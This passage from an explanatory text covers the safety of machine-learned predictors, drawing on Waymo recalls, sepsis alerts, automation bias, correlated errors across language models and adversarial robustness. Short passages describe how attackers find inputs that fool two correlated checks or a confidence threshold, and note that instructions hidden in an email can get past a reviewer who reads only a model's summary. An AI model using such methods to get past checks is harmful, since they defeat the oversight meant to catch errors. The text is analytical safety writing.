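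Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The features had not caused this behaviour before the update.

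The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The update did not end the violations. Austin had counted 23 cases by late January 2026, and a schools spokesperson said they had continued after the recall, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate and said that most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo finished installing it, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

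At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) report that on 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. This supports Waymo's point that human drivers break the rule too, but one stop cannot show whether they or Waymo's vehicles break it more often.

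The heavy-tail calculation assumed that engineers fix each kind of event permanently and never introduce new kinds. In this case, an update to one part of the software created a new kind of failure, and similar failures continued after the fix. If this is common, more driving reduces risk even less than the table suggests.

### Floods, roadworks and a hidden police officer

Waymo has since recalled its vehicles for failures in several other unusual conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could operate while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

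Freeway roadworks have been harder to deal with. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), five Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction on 18 May. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company had updated all its driverless vehicles by the end of June.

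Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes again that autumn, with eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited by the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong (*Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*). Waymo then tightened its restrictions, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California barred the company's vehicles from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The company said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The new recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

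A second recall on the same day followed a collision in May. A Waymo vehicle had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction cleared, the car moved off without a signal to go and hit a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo concluded the software had not kept following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight.

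The car in Tempe had also discarded information it needed. In both cases and in the flood, the car detected the hazard or signal in time but then predicted or planned badly. A test that measured only how often a car detects people, water and hand signals could have counted all three as successes.

### Are the cars still safer than human drivers?

A defender of self-driving cars can accept all of these failures and still argue that human drivers do worse. A fleet that injures fewer people per mile than human drivers would prevent injuries by replacing them, even if some of its mistakes look absurd. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that widespread use would let the cars cover more miles and improve faster, so delay could also lead to more deaths later.

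The early evidence on injuries was thin. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, examined 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They found 0.41 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, or about three vehicles in total. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles.

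The company's later figures are much stronger. Waymo compares the number of its vehicles' crashes that caused any reported injury with the number it would expect from human drivers:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 262 | 10 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 102 | 57 |
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 |
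| With a motorcycle | 31 | 6 |
| All other types | 138 | 26 |
| Total | 645 | 111 |

That is 83% fewer crashes with injuries, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 86%. The interval accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crash count, but not for errors in the human benchmark, which Waymo calculated itself. Even so, the benchmark would have to be almost six times too high for the advantage to disappear.

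Waymo makes a similar comparison for a single collision. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, while a fully attentive human driver would, according to its model, have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the child would probably have been hurt more seriously if a human had been driving.

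The objection refutes the claim that brittleness makes a fleet worse than human drivers overall. The four premises do not depend on that claim, and injuries per mile is an average. Critics also have several reasons to doubt that a low injury rate shows a fleet is safe.

*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* objects that the industry is claiming success on safety before it has enough data on deaths. Human drivers would cause about one death over 100 million miles. A fleet twice as deadly would still have about an 11% chance of causing none over that distance. Fewer injuries suggest fewer deaths only if the proportion of crashes that kill someone is roughly the same as for human drivers. That proportion might differ, because crashes after a car has entered a closed freeway lane at speed could be very rare but unusually deadly.

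Another difference is that human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, while thousands of robotaxis run the same software. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the traffic lights had gone out. Shared software can explain why many cars failed on the same day, and why seven entered the same kind of construction zone, without assuming bad luck. This is called common-cause failure, because many copies fail for the same reason. If such a failure is dangerous but the condition that causes it occurs only once in ten years, a fleet could have excellent safety statistics for nine years before the failure appears.

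A software update can spread a new fault just as widely. The release that caused the school-bus failures was in general use for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time. Human drivers would cause about 0.15 deaths over that distance. Even a release twice as deadly as human drivers would have a 74% chance of causing no deaths in those seven weeks. The fleet's earlier record could not reveal the problem either, because it came from different software.

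A good record in one place is also limited evidence about another. Kusano and colleagues' figures came from three cities. A company that expands to freeways, snow or new countries changes both $p_h$ and $p_e$, and may discover the failures only after it starts carrying passengers there.

A lower total can also hide who is harmed, just as an average accuracy hid the errors on patients without chest drains. In another paper, Koopman and Widen argue that a fleet should cause no more harm overall than human drivers in comparable conditions, and should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people or driving in ways that would count as negligent in a human. Waymo's figures are partial evidence on this. They show far fewer injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, but do not separately measure how safe children are around school buses.

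These replies do not refute the injury comparison. It is probably the best evidence available to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an average human driver in a city where Waymo has driven for years. It is less useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow the company's cars on freeways, where cars running the same software have repeatedly driven into closed lanes.

### How car safety standards treat unknown hazards

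ISO 21448, a car industry standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, deals with accidents in which nothing has broken. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", as when a camera and software work as their makers intended but are not good enough for the situation. It uses the term "triggering condition" for whatever sets off such a failure, such as low sun, an unusual vehicle or a person pushing a bicycle across a road. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed brake controller.

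The standard divides driving situations into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Confirm that the car handles them safely | No action needed until someone discovers them |
| Hazardous | Improve the design or restrict where the car operates, then test again | Search for them, so that they become known |

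Developers search for unknown hazards by analysing the system's weaknesses, simulating many combinations of conditions, and driving on real roads. They cannot prove they have found every hazard, so they set a limit on acceptable risk and gather evidence that the remaining risk is below it. They also keep monitoring the cars after release. Waymo's response to the flood fits this approach. After the incident revealed a hazardous situation, the company restricted where its cars could drive while it looked for a better solution.

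ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for systems that use AI and treats a learned model's wrong answers as a safety problem even when the program runs exactly as written. Developers have to consider causes such as gaps in the training data, specify what the data should cover, test the model against safety requirements and watch for changed conditions after release. This addresses brittleness more directly than a single accuracy target, but following it does not reveal how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered.

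Koopman and Widen argue that the terminology of industry safety standards generally emphasises reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and carries assumptions from a time when a human supervised the vehicle. This criticism applies less to ISO 21448 than to older standards, because ISO 21448 requires a search for hazards that nobody has identified. But if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, searching for them by driving has the same limit as fixing faults one at a time.

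## Whether people, backups and fallbacks catch the error

In the self-driving fleet example, something else prevented harm in four out of five misjudgements. That figure was made up, and premise 4 depends on the real one. A brittle predictor is tolerable if the system around it catches errors in time and can respond safely. The predictor might report low confidence and pass the case on, a person might review its answer, a second system might give a different answer, or the machine might switch to a harmless action, such as stopping. These safeguards generally work better against accidents than against attackers, who can look for errors that also get past the safeguards.

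### Answering only when confident

A predictor abstains when it passes a case on instead of answering. Suppose a bank loses $1,000 whenever its software approves a fraudulent payment, and a human check costs $5. If the software approves a payment with confidence $c$, the expected loss is $1{,}000(1-c)$ dollars, so it should abstain when

$$1{,}000(1-c)>5,\qquad\text{that is, when } c<99.5\%.$$

The rule works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches the share of answers that are right. If only 95% of payments approved at 99.5% confidence are legitimate, the bank loses an average of $50 per payment to save a $5 check.

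Even perfect calibration may not help. Software that is right about 95% of payments and reports 95% confidence for each one is perfectly calibrated, but the bank can't tell which payments to check. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AUC measures this too, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

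Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents and found that, although calibration improved in recent models, some of the newest were worse than older ones at separating their successes from their failures on the GAIA tasks.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who picks one of four options at random and honestly reports 25% confidence would have an expected score of

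$$0.25\,(0.25-1)^2+0.75\,(0.25-0)^2=0.1875.$$

Five of the 15 models did worse than this. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer but smaller than some of the others, scored 0.367. Its stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or above 80%. The best models are much better than the worst at reporting doubt, but one volunteer is weak evidence of how they compare with people.

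Models with good average scores can still make many confident errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers given by models from six laboratories in a test where the relevant evidence was buried. For 120 of those answers, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A user who checked only answers below 80 would have missed all 120. None of the models declined to answer, but the test gave them no credit for declining.

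Models can also be badly overconfident about work they have not yet done. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. They removed unsuitable problems, which left 87 with an average estimate of 62%. The model solved nine. The selection probably widened the gap, because a list of problems that look solvable will include many whose difficulty the model underestimated. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. Estimates like these could help a mathematician decide where to start, but they are too inaccurate for a bank to rely on when deciding which payments to approve unchecked.

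Confidence is a weaker safeguard against an attacker than against ordinary errors. If a system rejects answers below some level of confidence, the attacker can search for a change that produces a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, a classifier labelled an altered image of a pig an "airliner" with 99% confidence. An attacker may also want the system to abstain, since thousands of borderline cases can overwhelm the people who have to check them.

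### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network becomes more confident as inputs become less like the training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input.

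Now take an input and keep multiplying all its numbers by a larger and larger factor. Eventually it crosses its last border and stays in one region for good. From there on, each class's score changes at a constant rate. The network turns the scores $f_k$ into confidence with the formula

$$\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}},$$

which depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the score for "cat" rises by 3 with each unit of distance and the score for "dog" by 2. One unit out, the scores differ by 1 and the confidence in "cat" is 73%. Ten units out, they differ by 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, although the input may look nothing like a cat. In almost every direction, the confidence in some class tends to 100%.

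A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the network in this example still reaches 99.995% confidence, but at a hundred units instead of ten. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither dividing the scores nor rejecting low-confidence answers will detect such inputs.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image cannot be moved infinitely far from the data. It also does not apply to every classifier. Hein and colleagues show that an older design, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. They also trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on images of noise and on small alterations of that noise chosen to raise confidence. This training also lowered confidence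 on unrelated images and, in some cases, on adversarial examples.

Developers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but many detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise two popular kinds in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The first flags inputs on which the classifier is uncertain. It will flag a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog, even though such photographs may be common in the training data, but miss a truck that the classifier confidently calls a dog. The second flags inputs that are far from the training data in the network's internal representation. But a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may represent a truck much as it represents a dog, because its training didn't require features that separate them. Li and colleagues found that the problem persisted with larger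 models, more data and training on examples of outliers.

These detectors may still catch some accidents, such as a camera covered in mud. Adversarial examples are harder to catch this way because they can be almost identical to familiar inputs.

### The sepsis alarm

Human reviewers often rely on a predictor to choose which cases they look at. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection whose early symptoms resemble those of other conditions. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a part of their electronic records software that alerts staff when a patient's risk seems high. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

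A widely used sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases (67%) and sent alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the American heart and lung institute that supported the research. About 6,900 hospitalisations had an alert, and about 840 of those involved sepsis. Doctors who relied on the alerts would therefore miss two-thirds of sepsis cases and find sepsis about one time in eight when they responded to an alert.

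The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas its developer, Epic, had reported around 0.8. Part of the difference comes from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on an imprecise definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model can score well by reflecting their suspicion, much as the pneumonia classifier scored well by identifying the hospital. A model that does this adds little as a check on those doctors.

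Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version did better in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. When they set the alert threshold to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the health system, which could be early enough to save lives.

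Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

Even the better figures overstate the accuracy staff see. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and studies usually judge it by each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 when they evaluated the model this way but only 0.62 when they counted each prediction. Only 4% of individual positive predictions were right, so a nurse who checks one will usually find a false alarm.

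### When reviewers follow wrong advice

A reviewer who receives the right case may still accept the wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

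| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the formula for expected harm, $p_u$ was about 80% for inexperienced readers and 55% for very experienced ones. But the experiment compares right advice with wrong advice and reports no readings without advice. Some readers might have got the difficult cases wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists were also responding to a simulated product. A real one would probably make fewer errors, so readers might trust it more.

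In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI findings. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, but the result suggests that expertise can keep reviewers from being misled by this kind of false alarm.

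Training in AI may not be enough for doctors to catch a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult a language model. One group received error-free advice on six cases, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The newsletter AI-Rx gives diagnostic accuracy as 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. If the errors affected only those three cases, the second group's accuracy on them was about 23 percentage points lower.

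Doctors can also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well alone. So telling reviewers to be more sceptical could prevent some errors but cause others.

### A trial in which review worked

The best evidence for combining people with a predictor comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

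The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. In groups of about 53,000, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, so the trial's conclusion that AI-supported screening was no worse is more secure than the headline figure of 12% fewer interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI also detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

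This does not contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because MASAI measured results over all the women. A predictor that is seldom wrong can improve the average result even if radiologists rarely correct its errors. The Swedish design also limited the damage from an error. If a woman got a low score, her mammogram had no second reader, but a radiologist still looked at it.

Another trial found no sign that doctors copied a language model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the doctors noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

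Human reviewers have an advantage against attackers, because changes that fool a network often don't fool people. Anyone who looks at the altered image of the pig sees a pig. This helps only if a person looks at the input itself. A reviewer who reads a model's summary of an email will not see the instructions hidden in it. The reviewer also needs time to act. In Tempe, the operator would have had less than six seconds between the car's first detection of the pedestrian and the crash.

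### Two checks that fail together

Engineers often protect a system by adding a second check. If each check misses 1% of errors and their failures are independent, together they miss

$$0.01\times0.01=0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000. But if the second check fails in 60% of the cases that the first one misses, together they miss

$$0.01\times0.6=0.006,$$

or 60 in 10,000. Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference, since both would still have a miss rate of 1%.

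Two checks can fail together because of a common cause, such as fog, even if neither affects the other. Suppose two cameras detect every pedestrian in clear weather, but each misses half of the pedestrians in fog. If 2% of pedestrians appear in fog, each camera misses 1% overall. Even if their failures in fog are independent, both cameras miss the same pedestrian $0.02\times0.5\times0.5=0.5\%$ of the time, or 50 in 10,000.

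Adding more copies of a check does little to prevent failures that disable every copy at once. Suppose each check misses 100 errors in 10,000, with 10 of those misses coming from a shared cause and the rest occurring independently. Two checks together then miss about 11 errors, three miss about 10, and adding more cannot bring the total below 10.

Copies of one language model are an extreme case, because they share all their parameters. Running a model several times can catch errors that vary between runs. If it answers a question correctly in 80% of independent runs, a majority of three runs will be right 89.6% of the time. If it has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer every time, adding more runs won't correct the error.

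Using a different model as a backup may not catch the error, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. For a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

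This 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often one fails when the other does, as in the calculation above. On those questions, a system that compares two models' answers and asks a person to look when they differ would catch only about 40% of the cases in which both models were wrong. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so comparing them would have caught almost none of those errors.

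Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to share more wrong answers. More accurate models also tended to share more wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. Developers who choose the two best models available may therefore get less independence than they expect. Shared errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake.

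They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model that always ranked people the same way, 75% would get none. Some overlap is desirable, since good firms should often want the same people. But if a model underrates an applicant because of an irrelevant detail, every firm that uses it may pass that applicant over.

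Correlated errors also help an attacker, since attacks made for one model often work on others. An attacker who knows both checks can search for an input that passes both, even if such inputs are rare in ordinary use. A backup is harder to defeat if it works on different information. For example, a bank's daily limit on transfers still holds when a message fools every model that reads it.

### When the safe response causes harm

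Noticing a problem helps only if the system then responds safely. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, which added to her injuries.

Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another one. But Cruise told regulators that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The fallback relied on a prediction of what the car had hit and where that person or object now was, and the prediction was wrong. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month and changed the software so that the cars would stay stopped in more such cases.

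A default that is safe for one car can cause trouble when a whole fleet uses it. Stopping is reasonable for a single car that cannot interpret a dark traffic light, but when Waymo's cars stopped across San Francisco during the power failure, they blocked traffic.

Some tasks have a much better default than others:

| Task | Default when the predictor is unsure | What can go wrong by accident | What an attacker can gain |
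|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering spam | Deliver the message | The user reads some spam | The spam gets through |
| Approving payments | Hold the payment | A legitimate payment is late | Delays to someone else's payments |
| Unlocking a phone by face | Ask for the passcode | The owner loses a few seconds | Little, unless the attacker knows the passcode |
| Driving on a quiet street | Stop | The car blocks the lane | A way to trap the car |
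| Driving on a freeway | No reliable one | Another car hits the stopped one, or pulling over causes a crash | A way to cause either |
| Detecting sepsis | No safe one | Waiting leaves sepsis untreated, and treating everyone gives many people needless antibiotics | Usually nothing |

A default that protects against accidents can be useless against an attack. A spam filter that delivers doubtful messages protects users from losing real mail, but spammers can get their messages delivered by making the filter unsure. A filter that blocks doubtful messages stops this spam but can lose real mail.

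Developers can sometimes create a safe default by changing the task. If an agent drafts refunds for a person to approve, no money moves while it waits. If it issues them directly, the business may have to recover the money afterwards. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants are widely used despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer can review the code before it takes effect. A self-driving car on a freeway, however, cannot pause while someone checks its next move.

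## What the security case and the safety case have in common

Backups and human review let some errors through, so developers also need to find and remove errors before release. They can use the same method for security and safety, searching for failures much as an attacker does. But a predictor that resists attacks may be no more accurate at night or in fog, and may even be less accurate in ordinary conditions.

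### Searching for failures before release

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how much faster a guided search could find them in two kinds of agent that had learned by trial and error in simulators. One drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. Each run started with a random track shape or initial body posture.

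A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need over 300,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than it took to train the agent.

Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition. This network needed many examples of failure, but the finished agent rarely failed, so they used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed often. A bend where a half-trained driving agent fails is a good place to look for mistakes by the finished agent. They then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

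| Median of five agents for each task | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided runs to find a failure | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure at random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Extra time to train the failure predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

The median saving in runs was a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid.

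A search that aims at failures makes them look more common than they are. To estimate the true failure rate, the tester gives each run a weight:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, $p(x_t)$ is how often its starting condition comes up at random, and $q(x_t)$ is how often the tester chooses it. Suppose 1% of tracks are hard, and the agent crashes on a tenth of those and never on the rest. A tester who spends half of 1,000 runs on hard tracks will see about 50 crashes. Each crash counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. In 1,000 random runs, the tester would expect one crash and have a 37% chance of seeing none.

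With this weighting, Uesato and colleagues could reliably estimate the driving agent's failure rate to within a factor of three in 750 runs, compared with 11,000 random ones. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. Angell and colleagues used the same kind of weighting for language models, with a deliberately unsafe version of the model in place of the half-trained driver.

The method depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the finished one. Repeating the starting conditions that caused failures in training is less reliable. For one humanoid agent, this found no failures, although the agent could still fail from other starting conditions.

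Uesato and colleagues also searched only among starting conditions that the simulator could produce at random. Such a search suits rare accidents of a known kind, but it cannot find a hazard that nobody put in the simulator, and a heavy tail may contain many of those. An attacker is not limited to the simulator's situations either, so a developer looking for security weaknesses has to run a similar search over the inputs an attacker could submit.

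### Does resistance to attack help when conditions change?

Developers would save even more work if training a predictor to resist attacks also made it perform better in new conditions. There is some reason to expect this, since predictors that make more errors in random noise usually make more errors under attack too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as noise, simulated fog and adversarial changes. Others used unaltered images from new sources, including the rebuilt ImageNet test and photographs of objects in a variety of scenes.

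A more accurate classifier usually does better on new images too, so Taori and colleagues had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one classifier falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new images, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the new images, but it started ten points ahead. They therefore used 78 ordinary classifiers to estimate $\beta(a)$, the accuracy to expect on new images from a classifier with standard accuracy $a$. A classifier's effective robustness is how far it exceeds that expectation:

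$$\rho=a_{\text{new}}-\beta(a_{\text{standard}}).$$

Robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, and most techniques for improving robustness did not help with natural changes at all. Adversarial training did help in video tests that scored each classifier on its worst answer among neighbouring frames. Classifiers trained this way beat expectations by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. These tests are unusually like an attack, because the changes are small and the tester picks the most damaging one.

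Even there, the benefit did not make up for the accuracy lost through adversarial training. For one common network design, the adversarially trained versions lost less accuracy than expected from frame to frame, but still scored an average of 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version on the first video test and 0.7 points lower on the second.

Training on more varied data was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts. The gains were small, and some classifiers trained on 100 times more data than usual gained no robustness.

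Adversarial training can even make a predictor worse under changed conditions. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) later found that it can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, the kind of pattern that shortcuts rely on. Whether it does depends on how the training limits the changes to the inputs and how large the features are. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass may resist small attacks very well, because tiny changes to the pixels cannot remove a field of grass, but still fail when the cow is on a beach.

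Lost accuracy can cause more accidents in robots. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre and starts or stops in response to gestures. Networks with ordinary training performed best in realistic use, but the researchers could find patterns that made the robot crash. Networks trained with guarantees against such patterns were immune, but performed significantly worse in realistic use. The robot tended to perform worse as the guarantee became stricter.

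That result might have reflected outdated training methods, so Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested newer ones on 456 models across three tasks. In one task, a network steered a simulated car using camera images, and leaving the road counted as a crash. The newer methods helped, but the harm from lost accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. When training allowed the largest changes to the images, no model could drive safely even in summer and winter, the seasons it had trained on.

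None of the adversarially trained models could handle autumn or night driving either, which shows that resistance to small pixel changes was not enough to prepare them for those conditions. This does not prove that adversarial training caused the crashes, because the training data contained no autumn or night driving.

Researchers have tried to bring the two kinds of robustness closer together. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a proposal to train networks against natural variation, such as changes in lighting, weather and camera quality, instead of only against tiny pixel changes. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) mixed the parameters of several networks, each of which resisted a different kind of attack. They could then adapt the combined network to changed conditions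 by adjusting the mixture, using only a few examples.

Defending a system against attacks is most likely to prevent accidents too when the attacks resemble the conditions the system will meet. Searching for road scenes that a self-driving car misreads can help protect against both attacks and accidents, whereas training it against invisible pixel changes may not. Such a defence could even cause more accidents in a system that nobody attacks, such as a warehouse robot.

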